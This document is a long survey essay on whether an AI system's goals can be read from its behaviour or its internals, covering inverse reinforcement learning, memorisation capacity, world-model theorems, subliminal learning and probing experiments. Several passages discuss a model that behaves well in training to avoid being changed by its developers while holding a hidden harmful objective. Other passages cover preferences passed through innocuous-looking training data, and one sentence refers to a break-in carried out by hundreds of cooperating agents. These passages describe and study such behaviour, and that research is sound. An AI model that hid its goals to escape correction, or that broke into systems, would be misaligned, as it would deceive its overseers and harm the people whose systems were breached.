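Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. They represent the goal as a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount γ is normally between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

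Many reward functions have the same optimal policies. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way of producing them called potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a machine is in cell 3 of the corridor, the lamp is in cell 5, and the run ends when the machine reaches it. R is 8 for the step onto the lamp and 0 for everything else, and γ is ½. Let Φ be −8 for cell 3 and 0 for every other cell. The new rewards are then:

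- **stepping from 3 to 4:** 0 + ½ × 0 − (−8) = 8
- **staying in 3:** 0 + ½ × (−8) − (−8) = 4
- **stepping from 4 to 5:** 8 + ½ × 0 − 0 = 8

The table shows the totals for three things the machine could do. In the last two columns, the rewards are the same but the machine's discount rises to 0.9.

| What the machine does | R, γ = ½ | R′, γ = ½ | R, γ = 0.9 | R′, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right twice | 4 | 12 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
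| Waits one turn, then steps right twice | 2 | 10 | 6.48 | 17.68 |
| Stays in cell 3 for ever | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |

With γ at ½, shaping adds 8 to every total. Each step adds γΦ for the cell it leads to, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the term for the starting cell is left. The machine should go straight to the lamp under either reward. With γ at 0.9, the terms no longer cancel. A machine that uses R still goes to the lamp, but one that uses R′ never leaves cell 3. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that if an observer assumes even a slightly wrong discount, rewards that she can't tell apart by observing behaviour may be very different.

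The discount is part of the machine rather than one of its inputs, so only an engineer could change it and reveal the difference between R and R′. As long as the discount stays at ½, R′ ranks everything the machine could do exactly as R does. R′ may therefore be a roundabout way of storing the goal of reaching the lamp, rather than a hidden preference for cell 3. A functionalist who requires only everyday roles to match could then say that both machines have the same goal.

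Other pairs of rewards differ in more than form. Suppose that when the pharmacist refuses a dangerous dose, the patient gets it elsewhere half the time. One reward is 2 if the patient goes without the dose and 0 if he gets it elsewhere. Another is 1 for every refusal, whatever happens afterwards. Refusing is worth 1 on average under both, so the same actions are best under both. Yet a model with the first reward has a goal about what happens to patients, while the second reward gives a model only the goal of refusing.

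An observer would have to change the models' environment to separate these two rewards. Suppose each refusal also takes time, which lowers both rewards by 0.8, and three quarters of patients now get the drug elsewhere. The model whose reward depends on what happens to patients then gets ¼ × 2 − 0.8 = −0.3 for refusing, so it approves the dose. The other model still gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for refusing, so it refuses.

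Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these examples, together with changes of scale, cover every case of a certain kind. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can turn the first into the second by some combination of three changes:

- potential-based shaping;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
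- moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

They also proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's optimal actions doesn't determine how its reward ranks the alternatives. Seeing the machine go to the lamp shows that this is its best option, but not whether waiting is nearly as good or much worse. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more if it chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how bad the mistake is. Even then, Skalse and Abate found no guarantee that a reward inferred in one environment will predict what the agent does after the discount or the effects of its actions change.

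### Testing the agent in new environments

These results cover a single environment, whereas an input-output profile covers every possible input. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an observer could learn about an agent's goals by choosing its environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, a little less. The observer can test this by moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. If the agent then goes to y, it values y too.

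Ambiguity about an agent's rewards is called experimental if more experiments can remove it. The ambiguity that remains is representational. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what the agent would do in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

Amin and Singh give a procedure for finding how much an agent values each state, except for the scale and the constant. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find which it likes best and which it likes least. For each other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers cell 3 to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best state, but not to one with a 70 per cent chance, then cell 3 is worth between 0.6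 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). Each new gamble can halve the range, so ten are enough to find the value to within a thousandth. The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The procedure depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, its rewards must depend only on its current state, and the observer must be able to make any action lead to any state. The condition on rewards rules out R′, which also depends on the state the machine has just left. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that such assumptions hold for agents built from language models.

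The procedure also assumes that the agent has a goal, so it can help an observer find out which goal the agent has, but not whether it has one. Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything, including exactly what an agent with real preferences would do. Inverse reinforcement learning would attribute the goal of reaching the lamp to both machine A and machine B, since they take the same steps.

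When the observer can't choose the environments, the agent's beliefs add to the uncertainty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what someone who had watched an agent in one environment could predict about its decisions in another. They assumed that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to its model of the world, that this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the original environment, and that the observer can see the utility the agent gets.

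In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit everything the system has done so far. In one model, treatment 0 helps 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment 1 helps 80 per cent. In the other, treatment 0 helps 80 per cent and treatment 1 helps 40 per cent. An observer who knows that the system's goal is to help as many patients as possible still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

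For changes that fix a variable in this way, Bellot and colleagues found the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. This condition is more likely to hold if the new situation was common in the original environment. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Predicting a system's behaviour is harder if it has adopted a goal that is only correlated with the utility the observer sees. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing from its past behaviour about what it will do in a new environment. A strong assumption helps only a little. In the treatment example, Bellot and colleagues assumed that when the observed measure shows a healthy patient, the system's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. On a scale where −1 means no information and anything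 above 0 would rule out a treatment, the two treatments scored −0.64 and −0.82.

### Behavioural and internal objectives

This problem of an unobserved goal entered alignment research mainly through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published in 2019. They considered trained models that choose their outputs by searching for whatever scores best on some objective. Because training selects a model for its results, this objective may not be the one its developers were training for. They distinguished the model's mesa-objective, which it actually uses, from its behavioural objective, which it appears to pursue. They proposed that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover the behavioural objective from the model's behaviour.

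Given the results above, even perfect inverse reinforcement learning would often recover a set of objectives rather than one. Distinguishing behavioural from internal objectives is still useful, because "goal" can mean either. Machine C's behavioural objective is to reach the lamp, but its internal objective is arguably to match B, since its own target of cell 5 doesn't affect which steps it takes.

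The main worry is that a model could behave well while having a harmful internal objective. Arghal and colleagues, citing the 2019 paper, say that a system with misaligned internal goals could produce aligned behaviour when that is useful to it. The pharmacist's model could be like the spy in the hospital. Its goal might be to sell as much of the drug as possible, but it might refuse dangerous doses during training because approving them would lead its developers to change it.

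Causal-role functionalists can describe this danger easily, because they can identify the model's goal with its internal objective. Input-output functionalists can recognise it too, because a model that would approve dangerous doses once its developers could no longer change it already has a different input-output profile from the pharmacist's.

### If no possible input separates them

Input-output functionalists can argue more generally that two systems with the same input-output profile have the same goals. Suppose someone claims that two systems behave alike but have different goals. If some possible input would make them act differently, their profiles differ, and input-output functionalism allows them to have different goals. If no possible input would, then neither system would ever choose an outcome that the other would reject, whatever it learned or was offered, and it is hard to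 see what a difference in their goals could consist of.

This is a strong reply because in many of the best-known examples of hidden goals, some input would make the systems behave differently. The spy would act on an order, the agent in the maze would reveal its preference for y if someone moved the walls, and the model that cares only about having refused would keep refusing when refusals no longer protected anyone. Amin and Singh reason similarly about rewards, writing that two reward functions are not really "different" if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment.

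The argument is most convincing about rewards that differ only in scale, because the supposed difference in goals affects neither the agent's behavior nor its internal workings. It is less convincing about D and E, whose different weights enter into every decision, and about the programs that check harm and stock in opposite orders. An input-output functionalist has to deny that D cares more about harm than E, and that the two programs ever refuse the same dose for different reasons. She can reply that the systems differ in how they reach their decisions, but that no one would ever have reason to treat them differently in any circumstances.

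## What behaviour reveals about the inside of a trained network

Nobody can observe a trained network's complete input-output profile, because people can test it on only a small sample of its possible inputs. So we need to know how strongly good behaviour on a sample supports a claim about structure, for example that a model has something like machine B's target rather than a list of answers like machine A's. The network's fixed number of parameters settles part of this question.

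### The size of a complete table

A bit is a single 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits, because each extra bit doubles the number. A table that stores a separate *m*-bit output for each input therefore needs

*m* × 2ⁿ bits.

A lookup table only has to store outputs, because each input can serve as the address of its entry. Machine A has 25 inputs and three possible outputs. Each output takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so its 25 answers fit in 40 bits. In a corridor of a billion cells, machine A would need 10¹⁸ entries, while machine B's rule for stepping towards the lamp would hardly get longer.

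Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and receives 100 of them at a time. The number of possible inputs is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of 100 tokens. That is far fewer than Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, but storing the next token for each input takes about 17 bits, so a complete table needs about 1.7 × 10⁵⁰¹ bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is enough for a complete table of two-token inputs (1.7 × 10¹¹ bits) but not of three-token inputs (1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits), so no trained language model is a complete Blockhead.

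This doesn't rule out a table of only the inputs that people actually test, which could be much smaller, since most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Someone who knows a program's size can rule out this smaller table as well, but only with a great many tests. If a table contains *N* different inputs and outputs in total, telling them apart takes about log₂ *N* bits each, or *N* log₂ *N* bits in all. A program of a million bits has room for about 63,000 inputs and outputs, or 31,500 pairs, so it can't be using a table if it answers more questions than that correctly. For the trillion-parameter model, the limit is about 200 billion questions.

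### How much a network can memorise

Only some of a parameter's 16 bits are available for storing answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by remembering them. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

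The researchers then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data using the trained model than without it. That difference is the amount the model has memorised. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because a better-trained model might have stored more.

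The result also depends on what the model has to memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels.

Even the higher figures leave little room for memorising a modern training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.002 bits of capacity per token, while storing a token verbatim takes about 17 bits. Most of the model's success must therefore come from patterns that hold across many passages.

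Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to predict unseen text better once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. This may be because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages. When the dataset was large and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it barely more often than passages they had never seen. So even a word-perfect completion doesn't prove that a model has memorised the passage.

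Sharing information between inputs is not the same as having a goal, though, as the nine-entry version of machine A's table showed.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. An agent-like architecture might contain a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Garrabrant raised the question on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI alignment, and users there now call it the *Agent-Structure Problem*.

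Garrabrant doubted that a giant lookup table, the obvious candidate, was a counterexample, because it might be impossible to produce a table that behaved like an agent without using an agent to fill it in. He therefore suggested a broader conjecture, that the agent-like architecture might be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. Blockhead fits this conjecture because its programmers had goals and worked out every reply.

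Even if the broader conjecture is true, we may learn nothing from it about the pharmacist's model. The search might have happened during training, when many parameter settings were tried, and the pharmacist who supplied the answers might be the only one with the goal of protecting patients. Both kinds of functionalism concern the system that exists now, so a causal-role functionalist who denies that Blockhead wants anything will not change her mind because its programmers wanted something.

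In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) looks for a theorem about the system itself. He imagines running every possible program in a range of environments and keeping those that perform well. Some of these programs will be lookup tables. A lookup table's size grows exponentially with the running time, so limiting program length would remove them. He hopes the remaining programs would have more agent-like structure as the running time and the required performance increase.

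If every environment were a maze without loops, a program that always kept to the left-hand wall would solve them all without modelling the maze or comparing outcomes. A limit on length can't exclude this program, because it is very short. Harder and more varied environments might, because a simple rule is less likely to work in all of them.

Altair and his team had not settled how to measure agent-like structure, so they did not prove a theorem or even state an exact conjecture. A later LessWrong post, *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, proves a small result of this kind for very simple machines with finitely many states. Those that perform robustly, by the post's definition, must share a structural feature. Nobody has yet shown that good performance requires a stored goal.

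### World models in a general agent's choices

Researchers have proved more about world models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal is either a list of sub-goals to reach in order, such as cell 5 and then cell 2, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if its chance of success on every goal of depth *n* or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

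The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe them and get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions don't change over time. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain next state. An observer who knows only how the agent would act, given each goal, can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

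|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any *n* greater than 1. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so that an attempt to step right from cell 3 succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If an agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 up to depth 101, the error is at most

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.06.

To find the probability that a step right from cell 3 succeeds, the observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. The agent wins the first if it begins by stepping left and then succeeds in at most 7 of its next 10 attempts to step right from cell 3. It wins the second if it begins by stepping right and then succeeds in more than 7. The chances of winning are 32 and 68 per cent, so an optimal agent begins by stepping right. If the observer replaces 7 with 8, the chances become 62 and 38 per cent, and the agent begins by stepping left. The observer can infer from this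 switch that the success rate is close to 0.8, even though the agent never reports a probability.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's conditions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

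Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The theorem reveals little about an agent's own goals, because it assumes that someone else supplies them. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, because in the theorem the observer knows the goal and infers the environment. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will try to reach cell 5 or avoid it, depending on its instructions. If the pharmacist's model could carry out a wide enough range of instructions, its choices would have to encode what large doses do to patients, which a poisoner needs to know as much as a pharmacist does.

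The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two functionalisms either. The observer uses only the agent's choices, so the method would work equally well on a Blockhead that stored a choice for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues make a related point when they say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The size argument helps here, because a network too small to hold a complete table must produce its choices in a more compact way, and an obvious one is to store the probabilities once and reuse them. This makes a usable internal model likely but doesn't prove it exists.

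### Language models as tables of cases or circuits

Some writers think language models resemble lookup tables, even though they can't be complete ones. According to Tom Cunningham's unfinished 2026 essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. His example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A good chess player would play chmess nearly as well as chess, but Cunningham expects a typical language model to play it far worse than chess, because the model learned chess mostly by imitation.

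Cunningham allows that a model can perform a rare task by dividing it into common ones. Few people have asked for the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia in one request, but each half is ordinary. This concession makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a model solved a new problem, a defender could say that the solution combined familiar steps. The theory makes definite predictions only if somebody specifies in advance which tasks count as similar.

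The comparison with a table also fails because a table returns an answer only when the input matches an entry. A system that handles inputs similar to an entry has to work out what they have in common and adjust the answer. For example, there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of their products would take about 16 million bits, which a large model could easily store. For ten-digit numbers, the table would take about 5 × 10²¹ bits. A trillion-parameter model could not store that table, so if it reliably multiplied ten-digit numbers without a calculator, it could not be looking up the products.

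A writer on LessWrong proposed a different version in March 2026, in which the network stores circuits, or small pieces of computation, rather than cases. On this view, a language model contains an enormous number of circuits, which overlap in the same parameters. Each performs only a few steps in sequence, because a signal passes through a limited number of layers before the model produces a token. The model selects suitable circuits for each input and combines their results. The writer uses this to explain how models can be so capable without relentlessly pursuing a goal. As evidence, the writer says that models often try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure, and that when they misbehave they seem to take an opportunity rather than follow a larger plan.

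Readers objected that people also think with crude mechanisms and a small short-term memory, and that many simple circuits together can do something quite unlike what each does alone. They also pointed out that a model isn't limited to the tokens it has written, because its later layers can use internal states from earlier positions in the text. The writer conceded that written reasoning lets a model take many more steps in sequence, but had not worked out the implications. The observation about opportunistic misbehaviour looks weaker since the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

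Whether such a collection of circuits could have a goal depends on how the circuits are connected. If each circuit produced its own part of the behaviour, the model would be like machine A, and an engineer could change what it pursues only by changing the circuits one by one. But many shallow circuits could all read the same stored value, just as the lookup version of machine A uses the lamp's position to choose a column. Changing that value would redirect all of them. We can't tell which kind of model we have from the size and depth of the circuits.

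### Whether a mechanism can debunk a goal

People often say that a language model can't want anything because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that such a mechanical explanation undermines a mental one only if it is the better explanation and the two compete, so that anyone who accepts one has to reject the other.

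Explaining a network's behaviour by its mechanism probably doesn't usually conflict with explaining it by its goals. A neuroscientist can explain a person's movement by the firing of her neurons without denying that she moved because she was thirsty. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out desires has to explain why neurons don't. Predicting the next token doesn't rule out reasoning either, since the best way to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the conclusion.

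Even if the mechanical explanation competes with the one that mentions desires, it may not be better. It is simpler in one way, because it leaves out desires, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It multiplies matrices" is true whatever the model outputs, so it doesn't help anyone predict the output.

This reply works well against very general descriptions of a model, but less well against a specific one. A causal-role functionalist would count the discovery that the pharmacist's model was a lookup table against the claim that it wanted to protect patients. An input-output functionalist would not, because on that view no discovery about the mechanism can count against a desire as long as the model's input-output profile stays the same. So we have to say what a goal is before we can say whether a mechanism debunks one.

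Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss using behaviour to debunk claims about a model's abilities. A tutor who thinks a student understands arithmetic will reconsider if the student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Cunningham makes the same kind of argument about chmess. They reply that a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. For instance, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may provisionally attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to language models, but should be more cautious about conscious experience.

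### Same answers, different algorithms

Experiments on modular addition show that training can produce different mechanisms for the same task. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports two main algorithms in small networks trained to do it, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

A network that uses the clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, which add up to 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them, as in the formula

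cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the line from 1 to 7. Every answer has its own line, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can get the answer from the midpoint's line.

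This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4, for example, is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't reveal the answer. A network can avoid this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. But the distance from the centre still affects how clear the answer is. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is 0.87 from the centre, while the midpoint of 11 and 3 is only 0.5. Two networks could therefore give the same answer to every sum but assign it different probabilities. An input-output functionalist has to decide whether those probabilities are part of the profile.

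Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input, could switch it sharply from learning one of the two algorithms to learning the other. The networks often ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the difference is less deep than it looks. According to the Chinese remainder theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several suitable numbers. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The researchers found that groups of neurons in both kinds of network do something like this. In a pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to one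 number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, so the neuron approximately records a remainder. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer.

Whether the networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe them, which is the problem of grain again. Neither study is about goals, since a network that adds has no outcome to pursue. But they show that a researcher can't assume two models work the same way because they give the same answers, or even because they have nearly the same design.

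Kumar and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which compares pairs of networks that draw the same image by calculating a colour for each point. One network in each pair evolved over many generations, as people chose which images to develop further. The researchers trained the other in the standard way, by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could display its activity as a picture and see how the network built up the image.

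The evolved networks were fairly orderly inside, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information that belongs together is split between separate parts of the network, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, but results from a few networks that each draw a single image can't establish that large language models have them.

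If the pharmacist's model had a fractured representation, it might refuse dangerous doses through three unconnected mechanisms, one each for children, adults and people with kidney disease. Its answers could match those of a model with a single goal of protecting patients, but a causal-role functionalist would have reason to say that it had three narrower goals, or none.

### Subliminal learning

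The examples so far concern models that match on a whole task, but developers usually train a model to match its teacher on only some inputs. This can change the model's answers to apparently unrelated inputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains more than numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say "cat" much more often than before. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, such as being copies of the same model.

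A small example shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, both initially 0. The numbers it outputs depend on *u* + *v*, and its liking for cats is *u*. The teacher has *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so *u* + *v* = 1. The student starts as a copy of the original model, and training adjusts it until its *u* + *v* is also 1. Both parameters change equally because they have the same effect on the numbers, so the student ends with *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.5. It now matches the teacher's numbers and has half of the teacher's liking for cats. In a model with a different history, the liking for cats might depend on a third parameter that has no effect on the numbers, and training on the numbers would not change it.

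Later work shows that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model whose parameters are public. They trained each student on 10,000 of the teacher's replies, then asked it 50 versions of the question about animals, 100 times each. LoRA is a training method that needs less computing power because it leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adds a limited correction to them. The correction's rank determines how many parameters it adds. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, a correction of rank 8 adds 16,000.

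The effect was weak at very low ranks, stronger at middle ones and weak again at high ones. When the teacher favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters. A model with more freedom to change may learn to match the teacher's numbers without changing its preferences among animals.

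The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short text given before a conversation begins that tells a model what it is. The table gives the results for wolves at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
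| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in Gemma 3, one of Google's models, and traced it to the few places in the number lists where the teacher's love of an animal changed which digit it chose. When they left those digits out of training, the effect vanished. Nief and colleagues confirmed the result for Gemma 3 but found no effect in Llama 3.1, one of Meta's models. They concluded that LoRA is responsible. This may not apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for customers.

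An input-output functionalist can accept all of this, since some inputs reveal the student's liking for wolves, which makes it part of the student's input-output profile. But choosing those inputs is difficult. Someone who read the training data would have found only numbers, and someone who tested the student without its usual system prompt would have seen a rise from 8.9 to 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues located the change by intervening inside the model. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the preference for cats or eagles that other students had acquired, while applying it everywhere except that word removed nearly all of the preference.

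## What researchers have found by looking for goals inside models

A probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, can show that the information is present. A researcher has to intervene on that information to show that the model uses it. Even a state that the model uses may not be a goal. Machine B uses both its target and its record of its own position at every step. Changing the target gives B a new destination, while changing the record only makes its estimate of its position wrong.

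### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues used both methods on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text grid with symbols for walls, open cells, the model's position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing before choosing each step. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells wide and had six obstacle densities, from open grids to mazes without loops. The model attempted ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of width and density, and attempted each grid ten times.

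On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's steps were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Obstacles had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps were towards it. In another test, there were two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the key had no effect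 on its choice. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door. The model's behaviour is compatible both with wanting the key for its own sake and with mistakenly believing that it needed the key.

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe was given a cell's coordinates and had to identify what was there. On grids 11 cells wide, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1 per cent of cells, and a more flexible probe with a hidden layer correctly identified 75.7 per cent. The flexible probe located the goal and the model's position to within two cells on average, but it was worse at finding walls. A probe this flexible may compute part of the answer itself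 instead of extracting it from the activations, which is a milder form of the problem with unrestricted mappings.

Researchers used other probes to predict the model's route. The best one predicted the next step correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. Before the model reasoned, it predicted all of the next five steps correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

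Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the decoded maps could explain the model's mistakes. If the probe places the goal too far to the left, for example, a step to the left may be wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken steps were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from lack of a goal.

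But the decoded maps fit the model's behaviour less well than the real grids did. Averaged over the five sizes, 86.9 per cent of the model's steps were right for the real grid and 82.5 per cent for the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they made the probe choose only one cell for the goal and one for the model. The fit improved when they allowed several candidates for each, but that also makes it easier for any step to count as right.

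Only probes support the claims about maps and routes. The researchers also took pairs of small grids that called for different steps and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it, but only at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Copying all the layers at the grid tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, and copying them just before the answer is much like copying the answer, so these successes don't show that the model uses the map that the probes decoded.

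Even a successful intervention on the map might not have revealed a goal, because a model prompted to avoid the goal square would also have needed to represent the square's location.

### Plans that researchers could change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had more success with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. Looking ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the network has no built-in model of the game to look ahead with.

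The researchers guessed that the network stored two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for each square. Linear probes given only a single square's 32 numbers predicted both facts far better than similar probes given the board itself. Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan.

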